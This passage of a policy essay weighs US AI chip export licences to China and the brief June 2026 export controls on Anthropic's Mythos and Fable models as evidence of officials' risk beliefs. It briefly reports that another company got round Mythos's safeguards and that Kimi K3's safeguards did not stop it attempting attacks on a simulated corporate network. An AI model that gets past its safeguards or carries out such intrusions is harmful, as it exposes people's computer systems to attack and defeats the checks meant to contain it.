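The reasoning above treats the seller as having a single view, but the quarrels in Ottawa, Bonn and Washington showed that governments are divided. Suppose a sale makes sense only if it adds less than 1 percentage point of risk, and four departments put the added risk at 0.3, 0.8, 2 and 5 points. If each department can block the sale, it fails. If the head of the first department decides alone, the sale goes ahead even though the average estimate is about 2 points, and it shows only what that person believed.

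Four American departments (Commerce, State, Energy and Defense) have a say on export licences (Phillips-Robins 2025, *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*). But a president can decide before they do, as Trump did with the H200, hours after a federal prosecutor announced the H200 smuggling case (ChinaTalk, *EMERGENCY POD*).

The split continued into 2026. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's technology through distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger one. He also said Moonshot had probably used Nvidia chips for training. Later that day Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese companies for distillation. The Bureau of Industry and Security told Axios that it was investigating possible illegal exports of Blackwell chips (*Nvidia CEO to Washington*,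 2026). Meanwhile, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whom Axios credits with unusual influence over the administration, was dismissing fears of AI as "science fiction".

Huang's enthusiasm is poor evidence about the danger, because Nvidia receives most of the money from a sale and would bear almost none of the loss to the country. Its *s* is close to zero, so it could rationally sell at a very high *d*. Trump's gain may have included more than money. Phillips-Robins suggests Trump might have wanted a broader understanding with China, but notes that he seemed to have got nothing specific in return for the chips.

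### Better evidence than the sale

Papers that officials write for each other are usually the best evidence of what a seller believes, since the writers have less reason to reassure the public. American memoranda from 1974 show real fear about who might succeed the Shah, and the 1955 minutes on Atoms for Peace show that officials said little about proliferation when they discussed money and prestige. For chips, the public has mostly speeches and anonymous briefings. Some of the people involved have begun to talk about their work, including Krishnan, who gave an interview to the podcast *Law, disrupted* less than a month after leaving the White House. Recollections are weaker evidence, though, as Kissinger's 2005 account of the talks with Iran showed.

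A sale alone sets only an upper limit on the seller's estimate of the risk, but a condition that costs the seller money also sets a lower limit. Suppose the seller in the 10-billion-dollar deal gives up 1 billion dollars for inspections that halve the added risk. The inspections are worth the money only if they avert more than 1 billion dollars of expected loss. If the seller counts the whole 5-trillion-dollar loss as its own, it must put *d* above 0.04 percent. It must also think the expected loss from the remaining risk is less than the 9 billion dollars it still earns, which puts *d* below 0.36 percent.

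The H200 rule's 25 percent tariff brings money to the American government and does little to reduce the danger, so it is no evidence of worry. The rule's limit on volume reduces Nvidia's sales, and volume may matter more than which chip China gets. Phillips-Robins cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress that, without limits, China would buy more than 2 million H200s within a year. That would cut the American lead in total AI computing power from more than ten times China's to between 1.2 and 5 times. A couple of hundred thousand would leave most of the lead intact. The Commerce Department had approved 879,000 by May 2026, which is between those two figures. The limit suggests that officials saw some danger, but not that they were very worried.

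A seller may also delay a sale for reasons other than security. The Commerce Department took six months to approve the first chips for the Gulf after Trump promised them. Phillips-Robins reports that security was part of the reason, but that Lutnick was also holding out for the investment the Emirates had promised.

A seller that refuses to export its most dangerous items while selling others shows which ones it thinks are too dangerous to sell. When Trump allowed H200 sales to China, he still refused to allow sales of Blackwell chips, so he or his advisers presumably thought the harm from selling the best chips would outweigh the benefit. However, the H200 was already six times better than the best chip then available to China, according to a speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) briefing. If the administration keeps to its planned 18-month lag, Blackwell chips will eventually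 qualify for sale too. West Germany's refusal to sell Brazil centrifuges was stronger evidence of the seller's beliefs because Bonn did not plan to sell them later.

A government's response to new information is also evidence of what it believes. Giscard cancelled Iraq's graphite reactor after learning what it could make. Reagan kept certifying Pakistan as the intelligence about its nuclear program grew more alarming. The Trump administration reversed its ban on the H20 without publishing any finding that the risk had fallen, so what it stood to gain from selling had probably changed more than its view of the danger.

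The November 2026 rule on rented chips looks more like a response to new facts, since it followed the revelations about Megaspeed's dealings with Chinese companies. But *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huang had resigned from Nvidia the week before the rule, after admitting a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Morrison Foerster adds that people expected Congress to examine the administration's chip policy closely. Political embarrassment might have produced the same rule at the same time, even if nobody's estimate of the risk had changed.

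### The controls on AI models in 2026

If the American government feared what China could do with AI, its other policies should reflect that fear. In June 2026 it restricted two AI models much more severely than it had ever restricted the chips.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, even one working legally in the United States, could use its two strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser write in the legal publication Lawfare that this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of to chips. They argue that such controls cannot stop strong AI from spreading.

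The controls did not last long. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos. Brittany Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that the restrictions ended on 30 June, after a review of the security concerns. Fable returned to foreign users the next day with tighter safeguards. According to Compliance Week, an executive order of 2 June had directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days.

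Officials feared that the models could help people break into computer systems, and another company had reported getting round Mythos's safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent?* stresses that the letter was not public and that its reasons were known mostly from second-hand accounts. Anthropic called the episode a narrow misunderstanding and said that other available models could do the same things. A single-source report said that officials also feared a group linked to China had used Mythos. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official instead blamed Anthropic's response to the government's concerns.

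Between December and May, the same department approved hundreds of thousands of chips for Chinese companies. In June, it cut off access to two American models, even for allies. The simplest explanation is that it considered the models more dangerous than the chips. A model that finds security flaws can be used immediately, while a buyer of chips must still train or obtain a comparable model. This policy would be consistent but short-sighted, because chips eventually let a rival get such a model.

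A second explanation is that the government had less to gain from foreign access to Mythos than from selling the H200. It earned tariff money from the H200 and could use the chips in its dealings with Beijing, while the money from foreign subscriptions to Mythos went to Anthropic. When *G* is small, even a modest *d* is enough for a government to refuse, so the government may have treated the two exports differently without fearing one more than the other. The ban did cause diplomatic harm, however. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. It is unclear whether officials expected that harm when they sent the letter.

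The government may also have wanted to put pressure on Anthropic, with which it had quarrelled before. CFR's *Myths, Fables and Hard Truths About AI Governance* criticises Washington for regulating AI companies through improvised use of export controls and supply-chain designations. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that measures against AI risk can also serve as political leverage over companies. A refusal made for leverage is no better evidence of what a government fears than a sale made for money.

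Events in July tested the policy's consistency more severely. On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone would be able to download. A week later the British and American governments' AI testing bodies published a joint assessment, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarise. Kimi K3 broke through a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models, with their safeguards off, succeeded in six or seven. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

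American officials now faced a Chinese model with some of the abilities that had alarmed them in June, and Kratsios thought its developer had probably trained its models on Nvidia chips. Defenders of the H200 sales could reply that few H200s had reached China by then, and that the chips under investigation were Blackwells, which the rules already banned. They could also argue that the incident called for better enforcement rather than a change in licensing. Critics could answer that more H200s would give Moonshot and its rivals more computing power for the next model. Four months later, Washington tightened the rules on rented chips but left the H200 licences in force.
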